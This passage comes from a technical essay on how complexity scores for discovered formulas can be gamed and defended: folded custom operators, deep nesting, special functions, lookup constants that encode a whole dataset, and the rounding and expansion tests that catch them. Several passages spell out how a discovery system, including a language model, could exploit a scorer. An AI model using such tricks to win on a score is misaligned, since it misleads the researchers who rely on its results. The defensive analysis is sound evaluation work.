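The restriction works only if someone can tell which properties are natural. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender objected in *A Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (2009) that we have no independent way to check. The best theory in Lewis's privileged vocabulary might differ from the best theory scientists could ever reach, and nobody would know. They proposed measuring simplicity relative to a chosen set of basic terms, so that physics and ecology can each have laws in their own vocabulary. But nothing in their account then rules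 out F. A defender has to say that scientists choose their terms for purposes that F does not serve, such as predicting particular events.

The relative view is good enough for scoring. A scorer's designer can publish a base grammar and compare formulas within it without claiming that the grammar is built into nature. Even eml would be a fair, if inconvenient, choice as long as the designer fixes the grammar before the data arrive and applies it to every competing formula. The operator g would be unfair because the system built it from the readings it is supposed to explain.

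### New operators that earn their place

A permanent ban on new operators would also exclude some of the best ideas in science. Kinetic energy, ½·m·v², has 7 nodes when written out. Physicists gave it a symbol and used it for collisions, falling bodies, planets and gases. Entropy began in the study of heat engines and later became useful in chemistry and communication theory. Both are custom operators in the sense used here. Reuse justifies their short names, because someone who applies an established definition to a new problem cannot tailor it to the new data.

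The operator g fails this test because the numbers inside it describe one weight on one spring. Moving them out gives a better operator,

d(a, b, c, x) = a·exp(b·x)·cos(c·x).

A law that uses d has 5 nodes, and its three fitted constants stay visible to the scorer. The same operator can describe a plucked string, a car's suspension or the current in certain electrical circuits. It may belong in the vocabulary, but one formula fitted to one dataset cannot show whether it does.

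### Expanding every definition

Expansion means replacing each custom operator with its definition until only the base grammar remains. After expansion, y = g(x) again has 11 nodes, three constants and a combined score of 25.

*Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* shows how to build this into a search. Every five rounds, a language model reviews the current formulas and proposes at most two "motifs", named subexpressions without fitted constants. Later formulas can refer to a motif by name. For example, the inventory position x₁ + p₁ + p₂, the stock on hand plus two outstanding orders, takes 1 node as a motif instead of 5 as a sum. Before computing the complexity score, the program replaces every motif with its definition, including motifs inside other motifs, so using the name doesn't lower the score.

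The same study shows how short a folded formula can look. As a baseline, the researchers had Codex, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write rules for restocking perishable goods that arrive after a delay. They print the resulting rule with a symbol, E₁₀, that stands for ten nested terms estimating how much stock will outlast demand and expire. If E₁₀ and the other abbreviations each counted as one symbol, the rule would have 11 nodes and a combined score of about 23.5, by a hand count. The researchers disclose the definition and score the expanded rule, giving it an average score of 124.17, by far the highest of their four Codex baselines. Counting only the printed symbols would have missed about four fifths of the complexity.

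There is one exception to the expansion rule. The program charges the symbol ξ(C, t) as a single fitted constant, which costs 4 points, although its definition is

ξ(C, t) = round(C·(t + 1)) − round(C·t).

The symbol turns a fractional order into whole units. With C = 2.4, it gives orders of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 in the first five periods, which average 2.4. Written out in full, it would score 18 points by a hand count: 11 for its nodes, 5 for its depth and 2 for the constant C. Rounding is not on the study's list of nonlinear operators, so it adds no more points.

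The researchers state the exception openly, and their motive is reasonable. A shop cannot order 2.4 crates, and a rule should perhaps not score as more complex just for respecting that. But ξ also makes the order depend on the date, and counting less than its full definition changes a result. The classic base-stock rule, which orders enough to restore a target level, scores 19.5 with a cost gap of 16.2% (a measure of how far a rule's costs lie above the best found). It is missing from the complexity frontier because a rule containing ξ scores 15.5 with a gap of only 7.6%. If the score counted ξ's full definition, that rule would score about 28, and no rule on the study's published frontiers would dominate the base-stock rule. The study's two main discoveries both contain ξ, so their scores would rise by about the same amount and their order would stay the same.

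A definition that refers to itself never finishes expanding, so the inventory program rejects circular references. Expanded definitions can also grow very quickly. If the first one is x·x and each later one multiplies its predecessor by itself, the twentieth expands to about two million nodes. The scorer can still count them without writing them out, because each expanded definition has twice as many nodes as the one before, plus one.

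The definition must also exist in the base grammar. A PySR user who wants to export a custom operator writes it twice, once in Julia for the search and once for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A scorer that expands the SymPy version will miscount if the Julia version computes something different. The scorer should evaluate both versions on the same inputs and reject the operator if their outputs differ.

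### Charging for each definition once

Expansion counts the whole definition at every use, which overcounts an operator like d when many laws share it. Library-learning systems instead count the definition once and then count each use as a short call. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solves many programming problems and adds a new routine to its library if doing so shortens the combined description of the library and the solutions.

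The table compares the methods in nodes. The first column charges nothing for definitions, which is how the gaming works.

| | Definition free | Expansion | Definition charged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| g in one law | 2 | 11 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| d in one law | 5 | 11 | 11 + 5 = 16 |
| d in ten laws | 50 | 110 | 11 + 50 = 61 |

An operator used once now takes more nodes than the plain formula, so folding no longer improves the score. Across ten laws, d saves 49 nodes compared with expansion. In general, if a definition has D nodes, a call has u nodes and an expanded call has E nodes, the operator saves nodes overall when it is used more than D/(E − u) times. For d this threshold is 11/6, so two uses save one node.

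Expansion is the safer choice for a single dataset, because there is no reuse to reward and the result is easy to compare with other formulas. For a system that looks for laws across many datasets, it makes more sense to count an operator's definition only once. This would let the system discover something like energy, whereas expansion would add the full complexity of energy to the score of every law that uses it.

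Counting an operator's definition only once also gives the system a new way to game the score, because it can spread the definition over many laws. If the scorer reports the average complexity per law, d adds 16 nodes with one law and 6.1 with ten. A system that chooses its own problems could split one dataset into ten slices and report the same oscillation for each. It could also insert d into laws that do not need it, for example as a term with a coefficient close to zero. The scorer should therefore count a use only if the datasets are independent and removing the operator makes the fit clearly worse.

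Counting each definition only once also makes the score depend less on the starting vocabulary. In ordinary notation, eml has a 5-node definition and saves 2 nodes each time exp(x) − ln(y) occurs, so defining it reduces the total from the third use. If the base grammar were eml and 1, multiplication would be the custom operator. Its definition would take 17 nodes and each use would save 14, so defining it would reduce the total from the second use. A system that started with eml and studied many ordinary laws would soon add multiplication to its library. After that, the starting vocabulary would affect the score mainly through the one-time addition for definitions, whether the scorer counts nodes or bits. When only one or two laws share the definitions, that addition can still decide which formula looks simpler.

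## Nested functions and special functions

Expansion leaves sin(exp(sin(x))) unchanged, because all its operators already belong to the base grammar. The formula has only 4 nodes, yet its curve has two peaks and two valleys over one period, from −π to π. Multiplying the inner sine by a constant makes the curve oscillate much more. In sin(exp(3·sin(x))), which has 6 nodes, the exponential rises from 0.05 to 20 as x goes from −π/2 to π/2, taking the outer sine through about three full cycles. With 10 in place of 3, the formula still has 6 nodes, but the exponential reaches about 22,000 and the outer sine goes through roughly 3,500 cycles.

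A longer formula can have a much simpler curve. The polynomial 7x² + 3x + 5, an example from *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression*, has 9 nodes if a sum of three terms counts as one addition, but its curve is just a parabola.

### Why nesting extrapolates badly

In a nested formula, each outer function acts on the output of the functions inside it, including their errors. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole formula is the product of the slopes of its layers, so a few steep layers can turn a tiny inner error into a large error in the result.

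Suppose the true law is sin(exp(x)) and the optimiser returns sin(exp(1.01·x)), with a constant that is 1% too high. At x = 1, the two formulas differ by only about 0.025. At x = 5, the exponentials are about 148 and 156, which differ by more than a full cycle of the sine, so the prediction is worthless. By contrast, a 1% error in the 7 in the polynomial changes the result at x = 5 by less than 1%.

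The 4-node example is milder because its inner sine keeps the exponential between 0.37 and 2.72. Even so, measurements from a narrow range of x would provide little information about its peaks and valleys elsewhere.

### A score that grows with each layer

The sum of subtree sizes penalizes nesting, but not enough. It still gives sin(exp(sin(x))) a score of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, lower than the polynomial's 23.

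Michael Kommenda and his co-authors proposed a steeper penalty in *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression*. Their method starts at the leaves of the expression tree and computes each node's score from the scores of the nodes directly below it.

| Node | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Variable | 2 |
| + or − | sum of the parts' scores |
| × or ÷ | add 1 to each part's score, then multiply |
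| Square | (part's score)² |
| Square root | (part's score)³ |
| sin, cos, tan, exp, log | 2 to the power of the part's score |

For sin(exp(sin(x))), x scores 2, the inner sine 2² = 4, the exponential 2⁴ = 16 and the outer sine 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The polynomial scores 10 for 7x², 6 for 3x and 1 for 5, for a total of 17. A sine applied directly to x scores only 4, so the measure penalizes nested sines far more than single ones.

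Kommenda's dissertation, *Local Optimization and Complexity Control for Symbolic Regression* (2018), explains the extra 1 in the multiplication rule. Without it, a search could keep multiplying by constants without raising the formula's score. The dissertation also corrects the original paper's score for exp(sin(√x)) from 65,536 to about 10⁷⁷, the value the scoring rules give.

The 6-node formula sin(exp(3·sin(x))) scores 2¹⁰²⁴, which is just too large for a standard 64-bit floating-point number. A scorer that stores its results in that format would record infinity for this formula and for every more deeply nested one, so it could not rank them. The rule also assigns every constant the same complexity, so replacing the 3 with 10 adds thousands of cycles without raising the score.

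### What Kommenda found

The original paper compared four complexity scores on nine problems, with 50 evolutionary searches for each pairing of score and problem. Each search looked for formulas with low error and a low score, and the comparison used the most accurate formula from each search. Most differences in accuracy were not significant. The recursive score did best on Poly-10, a sum of products of ten variables, where its formulas left an average of 30% of the variation in the test data unexplained, compared with 56% for the node count. It did badly on a target that multiplies an exponential by powers, sines and cosines, with an average test error of 0.82, compared with 0.02 for the node count, although the very large spread suggests that a few bad runs account for much of the gap.

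The dissertation added more problems and counted the nodes beneath trigonometric, exponential and power functions. On the Tower problem, which uses measurements from a chemical plant, the recursive score and the node count gave almost the same median test error, 0.124 and 0.121. But the median formula size was 34.5 nodes with the recursive score and 77.5 with the node count. The median number of nodes beneath trigonometric functions was 0 with the recursive score and 37 with the node count.

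On the Friedman problem, whose true formula contains two exponentials, the recursive score gave a somewhat higher test error than the other scores (0.155, compared with 0.143 for the node count). Kommenda suggests that the score steered the search away from terms in the true formula. This may be right, but the median formula found with the node count had no exponentials either.

Evolutionary search can also produce deep nesting when there is no complexity score to exploit. In one search that selected formulas only for accuracy, the best formula contained the correct law plus two terms of nested sines, cosines and tangents, multiplied by factors below one millionth. The formula had 54 nodes after simplification, compared with 10 for the law alone. All of these were blind searches, so they can't show whether a language model would deliberately nest functions to save nodes.

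### Measuring the curve instead of the formula

A complexity score can also be based on how complicated a formula's curve is, rather than on its expression tree. *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure* (Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog, 2009) introduced the order of nonlinearity, which is the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates a formula to a set precision. A straight line has order 1 and a parabola has order 2. The formula sin(exp(sin(x))) has an order of about 12 to 14 over the range from −π to π, at a precision of 0.01.

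| Score | sin(exp(sin(x))) | 7x² + 3x + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | 4 | 9 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 10 | 23 |
| Recursive score | 65,536 | 17 |
| Order of nonlinearity, −π to π | 12–14 | 2 |

The measure is meant to reduce overfitting as well as nesting. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) explains that overfitted formulas tend to oscillate strongly, and only a high-degree polynomial can follow the oscillations. On all nine regression problems that Vladislavleva and colleagues tested, formulas extrapolated much better when the search minimised error and the order of nonlinearity than when it minimised error and a size-based score. Alternating between the two complexity scores each generation produced formulas that were both compact and smooth.

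The result depends on the chosen precision. According to *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026), the order of √x can be two, eight or undefined. The paper therefore runs its main experiments on functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1, where the order has an exact value. The result also depends on the range of inputs. Between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree 5 approximates sin(exp(sin(x))) well enough that a scorer using only this range would rate the formula as fairly simple.

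The choice of evaluation points can also make a complexity score misleading. Kommenda gives an example for a related measure, functional complexity, which counts how often a curve changes direction. If the scorer evaluates a sine only at multiples of π, every value is zero, and so is the measure. A system could exploit this with a formula that is smooth at the measured points and oscillates between them. The scorer should therefore choose its own evaluation points, include many that are not in the data, and keep them hidden from the system.

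Measuring a formula's behaviour can also correct a complexity score that is too high. *TSGP-2* (2026) points out that (0.2·x + 0.5)² contains a square but is almost a straight line over the range the paper considers. Its measure fits a linear function to a formula's outputs and calculates how much of their variation the line explains. Kommenda's rule gives the squared form 49 points and the multiplied-out polynomial 17, although the two are the same function.

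### Hard limits on nesting

The simplest defence is to forbid certain combinations. PySR has a setting that limits how many times one operator may appear inside another. If the user sets the limit for sines inside sines to 0, the search cannot return sin(exp(sin(x))). By default there is no limit, and the user has to list each pair of operators separately.

A rule that limits sines inside sines but not sines inside cosines is easy to get around. Since sin(u) = cos(u − π/2), a system can write sin(exp(sin(x))) as cos(exp(sin(x)) − 1.5708), which has 6 nodes and no sine inside a sine. The user would also have to limit sines inside cosines and check the definitions of any custom operators for sines.

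PySR can also limit the size of an operator's argument, but this doesn't separate harmless arguments from complicated ones. The damped oscillation needs cos(c·x), whose argument has 3 nodes. Since exp(sin(x)) also has 3 nodes, any size limit that allows c·x as an argument allows exp(sin(x)) too.

Hard limits on nesting can exclude genuine laws. A frequency-modulated radio signal follows a formula such as cos(a·x + b·sin(c·x)), which has a sine inside a cosine. Such a limit would make this formula impossible to find, whereas a high complexity score would only put it at a disadvantage.

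### One function with many shapes

Special functions, which are named functions beyond those on an ordinary calculator, can hide complexity without any nesting. PySR offers several as single operators, including erf, which is related to the area under a bell curve. The formula erf(x) has 2 nodes. No finite combination of arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions equals erf, so expansion can't break it down unless the base grammar includes integrals or infinite sums.

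The Meijer G-function is far more flexible. It is the integral of a ratio of gamma functions (which extend the factorial beyond whole numbers) multiplied by a power of the input. Two lists of adjustable numbers, a₁ to aₚ and b₁ to b_q, determine the gamma functions, and two whole numbers, m and n, determine which of them are in the numerator.

A small branch of the family shows how this works. With no a's, two b's, m = 1 and n = 0, set the first b to 0, leave the second free and use x²/4 as the input. The integral then becomes the sum

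G_b(x) = Σ (−1)ᵏ·(x/2)²ᵏ / (k!·Γ(k + 1 − b)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where Γ is the gamma function. Changing b alone gives three familiar functions:

| b | G_b(x) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | cos(x)/√π |
| 0 | J₀(x), the Bessel function that describes ripples on a circular drum |
| −1/2 | 2·sin(x)/(√π·x) |

At most values between these, the function has no common name. Other choices of the two lists give exponentials, logarithms and arctangents.

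This flexibility has a legitimate use. In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019), Alaa and van der Schaar used it to find a readable formula for what a trained model had learned. An ordinary search has to jump from an exponential to a cosine, but a G-function can move smoothly from one to the other as its parameters change. Their method splits a function of several variables into functions of one variable, represents each with a G-function and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. If the result is not an accepted kind of formula, the method looks for one at nearby parameter values and uses a polynomial if it finds none. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020) also tunes Meijer G-functions to produce interpretable models.

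In one test, Alaa and van der Schaar recovered the Bessel function J₀(10·√x) with an R² of 0.999, while an ordinary symbolic regression program returned a parabola with an R² of 0.116. The Bessel function they recovered had order 0.0003, although the true order is 0. A node count that treats the order as part of the function's name would leave out this fitted number.

The same happens on a larger scale if a scorer counts G(x) as 2 nodes. A G-function with two a's and two b's has four adjustable parameters, which at 10 bits each carry 40 bits, about as much as 12 symbols from a ten-symbol base grammar. Mathematicians defined the G-function long before these datasets existed, so it passes the test that the operator g failed in the previous section. But the system chooses the parameters to fit the data, so the scorer should count each one as a fitted constant. It should also give the G-function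 itself a higher weight than a cosine, because the G-function can represent many more functions.

### The objection from true laws

Some true laws of nature contain exponentials, square roots or Bessel functions, so a score that penalises these functions will also penalise those laws. The table applies Kommenda's rule to several well-known formulas, with x³ written as x·x·x.

| Formula | Node count | Recursive score |
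|---|---|---|
| sin(exp(sin(x))) | 4 | 65,536 |
| Kepler's third law, k·r·√r | 6 | 56 |
| Kepler's third law, k·√(r·r·r) | 8 | 54,002 |
| Planck's law, a·x³/(exp(b·x) − 1) | 14 | 4,158 |
| Damped oscillation | 11 | 8,515 |
| Gaussian, exp(c·(x − m)²) | 7 | 1,048,576 |

The Gaussian, one of the most common curves in science, scores 16 times as high as the nested sine. The two versions of Kepler's law are the same function, but one scores nearly a thousand times as high as the other. Multiplying out the square in the Gaussian cuts its score to 131,072, even though it increases the tree from 7 nodes to 11. A scorer should therefore simplify all formulas by the same procedure before comparing them.

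One response is to choose the allowed functions and their weights to suit the field. Alaa and van der Schaar consider Bessel functions interpretable in experimental physics but suggest that medical applications might need simpler expressions. De Santis and colleagues let users remove the exponential where an exponential relationship is implausible. Kommenda's rule doesn't cover J₀, but a physicist could score it the same way as a cosine. The shape of a vibrating drum, J₀(k·r), would then score 64. As with the base grammar, the user must make these choices before the search.

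A second reply is that a high score need not rule a law out. The Gaussian stays on a Pareto front as long as no simpler formula fits at least as well, whether its score is a thousand or a million. The size of the score does matter for PySR's selection rule, which divides by the increase in complexity, and for its default complexity limit of 30. A user who loads Kommenda's rule into PySR could take the base-2 logarithm of the scores, which gives 16 for the nested sine and 20 for the Gaussian. Neither the Pareto front nor the logarithm guarantees that the search will find a complicated law, as Kommenda's results on the harder targets show.

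Measuring the curve gives the Gaussian a fairer score. A polynomial of degree 8 approximates it to within 0.01 over three standard deviations either side of its centre, so it has a lower order of nonlinearity than the nested sine. But the damped oscillation gets a worse score. If the weight swings back and forth ten times, it crosses its resting position 20 times, and a polynomial that follows every swing needs a degree of at least 20. Recording twice as many visible swings doubles that minimum, although the law is the same.

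In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) instead judge a formula by how hard it is to use for a particular analysis, in this case working out how the output responds when one input changes. By that standard, a physicist could accept a long formula whose response to each input is easy to work out and reject a short nested one.

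## Constants that store the data

Each constant in a formula counts as one node, regardless of its size or number of digits. A 300-digit number therefore adds no more to the node count than 3.2 does, but it can store a whole dataset. A constant whose digits store the data points instead of a physical quantity is a lookup constant.

### Packing readings into one number

Take the readings 0.31, 0.74 and 0.52 and write their digits one after another to get θ = 0.317452. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.7452, which is the second reading to within 0.01. Doing it again leaves 0.52. If x numbers the readings from 0 and frac drops the whole-number part, then

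y = frac(θ·100^x)

returns all three readings with 6 nodes. A longer θ would return 3,000 readings, still with 6 nodes.

Few base grammars include frac, and a formula full of jumps would look odd to a physicist. In *One parameter is always enough* (2018), Steven Piantadosi built the same mechanism out of smooth functions. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, derives the formula step by step, in binary:

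1. Rescale the readings to lie between 0 and 1. Replace each reading y with u = arcsin(√y)/(2π), so that sin²(2πu) gives y back.
2. Write each u with τ bits and join all the bits into one long binary fraction α.
3. Doubling a binary fraction moves every bit one place to the left. Multiplying α by 2^(τx) therefore brings the block for reading x to the front and pushes the earlier blocks into the whole-number part.
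4. Apply sin²(2π·…) to the result. This function repeats at every whole number, so the whole-number part has no effect and frac is unnecessary.
5. Define θ = sin²(2πα), which makes 2πα equal to arcsin√θ.

The result is

y = sin²(2^(τx)·arcsin√θ).

Each step of x moves to the next τ bits. The bits that follow a block add a small error, which Boué shows is always less than 2π/2^τ. With τ = 10, this limit is about 0.006, or just over 6 of the instrument's 1,024 levels, so every reading stays within the 16-level band that counted as a fit in the first section.

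### The same score as the true law

If the 100 readings of the damped oscillation are numbered from 0 to 99, the lookup formula fits them with 11 nodes: a square, a sine, two multiplications, a power, an arcsine, a square root, x, and the numbers 2, τ and θ. The true law also has 11 nodes, but it has three fitted constants where the lookup formula has one.

The formula can be shorter still, because the optimiser could fit φ = arcsin√θ directly and 2^(10x) equals 1024^x. If the readings run from −1 to 1, the square is also unnecessary, which leaves sin(φ·1024^x). The table treats every operator except multiplication as nonlinear.

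| Score | Damped oscillation | sin²(2^(10x)·arcsin√θ) | sin(φ·1024^x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Fitted constants | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 36 | 47 | 17 |
| Combined score | 25 | 26.5 | 15 |

A scorer that treats every number in a formula as a fitted constant would count three in the longer version and two in the shorter one, so the shorter one would still score better than the true law.

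Kommenda's recursive score does penalise this trick, because it rises steeply when a sine contains an exponential. The score is about 10³⁹ for sin(φ·1024^x), compared with 8,515 for the damped oscillation. But other lookup formulas have no exponential. *NeuronSeek* (2025) describes an earlier construction that fits any list of numbers between 0 and 1 with frac(θ/(π + n)), where n is the index of each point. A sine works in place of frac because it also repeats. The formula sin(θ/(π + x)) has 6 nodes and a recursive score of only 256, so it is far simpler than the true law by this measure. *NeuronSeek* notes that θ has to grow as the permitted error shrinks.

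### Counting the digits

These scores leave out the complexity of θ, which needs 1,000 bits, or about 301 decimal digits, to store the 100 readings. The readings contain the same amount of information, so the formula has compressed nothing. With a different θ, it would fit any other record of 100 readings equally well, so its good fit is not evidence of a law.

*spfit*, an R program that implements Boué's method, fits a single constant to R's built-in record of carbon dioxide in the air, which has 468 monthly values from 1959 to 1997. The program's page prints 31 decimal places of the constant and gives the number of remaining digits as 1,661, for a total of 1,692. The constant therefore holds about 5,620 bits, or 12.0 bits per value, which suggests that the program used τ = 12.

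The constant begins with 0.0417, which is the first measurement, 315.42 parts per million, rescaled so that the lowest value in the record is 0 and the highest is 1. The next few digits begin to encode February 1959. The constant has 3.6 digits per month, so it is little more than the original table with the decimal points removed.

Boué also fits the S&P 500 share index, storing 95 daily prices at 8 bits each in about 230 digits. After the 95th day, the digits run out, and the formula returns random values within the range of the earlier prices.

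Ordinary number formats get in the way of all this. A standard 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 significant bits, enough for five of the 100 readings. Boué uses a software library for numbers of any length, and a search program that stores its constants in a standard format can't reproduce his fits. Python's whole numbers have no such limit, though. If N is a whole number of up to 302 digits that holds the 100 readings, and x is a whole number, then

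```
N >> 10*x & 1023
```

shifts N by 10 bits for each step of x and keeps the last 10 bits, which returns every reading exactly. With N written out in the code, the expression has 11 parser nodes by a hand count, compared with 28 for the damped oscillation. A scorer like the one in MOT-SR would rate it as much the simpler of the two.

### Other constants with unlimited capacity

Statisticians knew long before 2018 that one adjustable number can make a model too flexible. The standard example is a classifier that puts a point x in one class if sin(ωx) is positive and in the other if it is negative. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of suitably arranged points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. The sin(ωx) family can do this for any number of suitably arranged points, so its VC dimension is infinite even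 though ω is its only parameter.

The proof uses a lookup constant, ω. The points x are at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Setting ω = 1011π makes sin(ωx) negative at the first and third points and positive at the second. The products ωx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and a sine is negative just after an odd multiple of π and positive just after an even one. The digits of 1011 before the final 1, read from right to left, are the class labels, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. Labeling more points takes more digits.

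A plain sine cannot store arbitrary data at evenly spaced points. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, no value of ω gives the signs plus, plus, minus, plus. The formula from Piantadosi and Boué needs its exponential to get around this limit.

Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved a much more general result for neural networks. An activation is the function that each unit of a network applies to its weighted inputs. Yarotsky calls a finite set of activations superexpressive if a network that uses them, with a size that depends only on the number of inputs, can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy when only the weights are changed. Sine and arcsine together form such a set.

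Yarotsky's simplest proof divides the range of inputs into N small cells and numbers them. For cell n, the network computes the fractional part of s·aₙ, where the numbers a₁ to a_N have no linear relation with whole-number coefficients. As s runs through the real numbers, the list of N outputs comes arbitrarily close to every list of N values between 0 and 1. Some value of s therefore approximates the function in every cell. Yarotsky acknowledges that the approximation's complexity is hidden in the weights, and that finding s by the method in his proof is practically infeasible even for fairly small N.

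Later work has made the cost explicit. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, store the function in one large whole number, using remainders. To store the values 3, 0 and 4, for example, one can give the cells the divisors 5, 7 and 9 and use the number 238, which leaves exactly those remainders. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a suitable number exists as long as no two divisors share a factor. For functions whose slope stays below a fixed limit, the number of bits in the largest weight grows no faster than

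ε^(−2D)·log(1/ε),

where ε is the permitted error and D the number of inputs. With one input, halving the error slightly more than quadruples this bound. A plain table of values would only need slightly more than twice as many bits, so the clever constant may well be longer than the table it replaces.

Requiring a formula to have the right slopes as well as the right values doesn't prevent it from storing the data in its constants. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) proves that a network of fixed size can match both for a large class of smooth functions.

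Tupper's formula, which Jeff Tupper published in 2001, does the same with pictures. It is a short inequality that is true or false at each point of the plane. Colouring the points where it is true, in a strip 106 units wide and 17 units high, produces a picture of the inequality itself. The strip starts at a height given by a 543-digit whole number, which stores the picture's 106·17 = 1,802 pixels, one bit each. Every other picture of this size appears at some other height.

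A famous formula for prime numbers has a similar flaw. William Mills proved in 1947 that there is a constant A for which

floor(A^(3ⁿ)),

where floor rounds down to a whole number, is prime for every n from 1 upwards. With A = 1.30637788…, the first four values are 2, 11, 1,361 and 2,521,008,887. The formula has 6 nodes, but mathematicians compute the digits of A from the primes, so it can't lead them to a prime they haven't already found.

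In *What Is an Answer?* (1982), Herbert Wilf proposed accepting a formula that counts mathematical objects as an answer only if computing it takes much less work than listing the objects. A lookup formula fails a similar test, because calculating the 100th reading from θ takes more work than looking it up in a table.

### Why the precision of constants needs a limit

A formula's K constants, at p bits each, can take 2^(K·p) combinations of values. Limiting the number of nodes limits K, but without a limit on p the number of combinations is still infinite, so neither the node count nor the number of parameters limits what a formula can fit. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* avoids this problem by relating a model's complexity to how many distinguishable distributions it contains, however many parameters it has.

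Mother Jones quotes Piantadosi's warning that machine-learning work on discovering equations needs great care, because some simple models can fit any dataset. There appears to be no published case of a discovery system storing its data in a constant to lower its complexity score. An ordinary search is unlikely to do this by accident, because the error of sin(φ·1024^x) jumps up and down so rapidly as φ changes that a numerical optimiser has no slope to follow. A language model that can reproduce the construction could instead compute the constant directly from the readings, as Boué's code does, if it had access to the data and permission to write its own constants.

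Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a leaderboard for the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. The ranking counts distinct parameters and ignores their precision, so extra digits don't affect an entry's rank. The smallest entry with hand-written weights has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one has 62.

Two of the hand-written entries use 64-bit numbers. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains why one of them, which has 36 parameters, does so. The network keeps the whole sum in a single value, which takes at least 11 digits, and a 32-bit number holds only about 7. The extra digits are in an intermediate result, so this is not a lookup constant, and the author wrote the network mostly without AI. Still, the ranking did not penalize extra precision, and he used it to save parameters.

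By contrast, Parameter Golf, the contest mentioned earlier, limited the weights and training code to a combined 16 megabytes, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Every bit of precision counted toward that limit, and several successful entrants stored their weights at lower precision.

### Rounding the constants

A simple test for lookup constants is to round each constant to 3 or 4 significant digits, refit the others and see how much the error grows. In a damped oscillation with b = −0.0214 and c = 0.628319, which swings ten times in 100 readings, rounding c to 0.628 changes each prediction by at most about 0.6% of the first swing, even before refitting. If we round the carbon dioxide constant to 0.04168, the formula still gives the first month's value correctly and the second roughly, but the other 466 values are unrelated to the measurements.

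Three or four digits is a reasonable default for a dataset of this size. *Thinking about the brain* explains that N data points typically determine a parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√N. A single 10-bit reading gives about three decimal digits. One hundred readings therefore give one more, and a million could justify six or so.

Refitting matters because rounding one constant can change the best value of another. Suppose a formula for the carbon dioxide record contains the yearly cycle cos(6.283185·x + d), with x as the calendar year. Rounding the frequency to 6.283 shifts the cycle in 1959 by about three weeks. Refitting d reduces the shift to less than half a day across the 39 years.

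A more informative version of the test keeps 1 digit of a constant, then 2, then 3, and records the error each time. For an ordinary constant, the error soon falls to the level of the measurement noise, and further digits make no difference. For the lookup constant of the damped oscillation, about every three additional digits let the formula match one more reading, and this continues to the last reading, which still changes if the 300th digit is changed.

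### Where the rounding test goes wrong

True laws can fail the test if the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly. The standard example is the logistic map, a rule that computes each value from the one before:

z → 4·z·(1 − z).

Since 4·sin²(u)·cos²(u) = sin²(2u), each step doubles the angle u. The value after x steps is therefore sin²(2^x·arcsin√θ), where θ is the starting value. This is the lookup formula with τ = 1, and it would be the correct law for a population that followed the logistic map. Predicting 100 readings to 10 bits requires a starting value of about 110 bits, or 33 digits. With 4 digits, the predictions fail after about a dozen steps.

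The scorer can test such a law fairly by predicting each value from the measured value before it. The logistic map magnifies a measurement error by a factor of at most four in one step, so 10-bit readings are accurate enough to predict the next value. In the lookup formula with τ = 10, each step doubles the angle ten times. This magnifies an error in the angle about a thousandfold, so a 10-bit reading contains practically no information about the next one.

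Some physical constants also need many digits. Physicists know the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, to about 12 digits, and a formula that predicts spectral lines precisely needs most of them. If the constant was published before the data arrived, the scorer can accept it from a fixed list, along with numbers such as π. A newly fitted constant is harder to judge. Astronomers know the rotation periods of some pulsars (rapidly spinning stars) to more than a dozen digits, because a tiny error in the period adds up over billions of rotations. If a formula fails the rounding test, the scorer should therefore inspect it, and reject it only if the measurements could not have determined so many digits.

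Yarotsky also proves that no finite set of the usual activations without sines or cosines is superexpressive, which suggests another check. The output of a fixed-size network built from these activations can change sign only a limited number of times, whatever its weights, so the network can't follow an arbitrarily fast oscillation. A sine removes this limit because its input can run through any number of cycles.

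A scorer could therefore count the cycles each sine or cosine goes through over the range of the data. The damped oscillation goes through 10 cycles in 100 readings, while sin(φ·1024^x) can go through around 10²⁹⁸. With 100 evenly spaced readings, a frequency above 50 cycles is indistinguishable from a lower one, so a plain sine above that limit is worth checking. This test would also flag the pulsar, and frac and floor would need a similar limit on how many times they jump.

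A system can also pass the rounding test by spreading the data over many constants. Four digits hold about 13 bits, so 75 four-digit constants can store the 1,000 bits of the damped oscillation, and rounding them to four digits changes nothing. But a formula with 75 separate constants has at least 149 nodes, and PySR's default complexity limit is 30. Under that limit, a formula that uses x has room for at most 14 constants, which could hold 742 of the 1,000 bits at 53 bits each but hold only about 186 at four digits each. Combining rounding with a node limit restricts storage in this way only if the scorer counts each constant as a separate node, rather than counting a whole array of constants as one.

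## Piecewise terms and built-in tables

If a scorer counts a whole array of constants as one node, a formula can contain a table of answers and look them up. A table is the extreme case of a piecewise formula, which follows different rules for different ranges of its input. Engineers and shopkeepers use piecewise formulas for good reasons, so a scorer can't simply forbid them. But each extra case lets a formula fit a few readings separately, and with enough cases it can fit any set of readings.

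### Branches in plain sight

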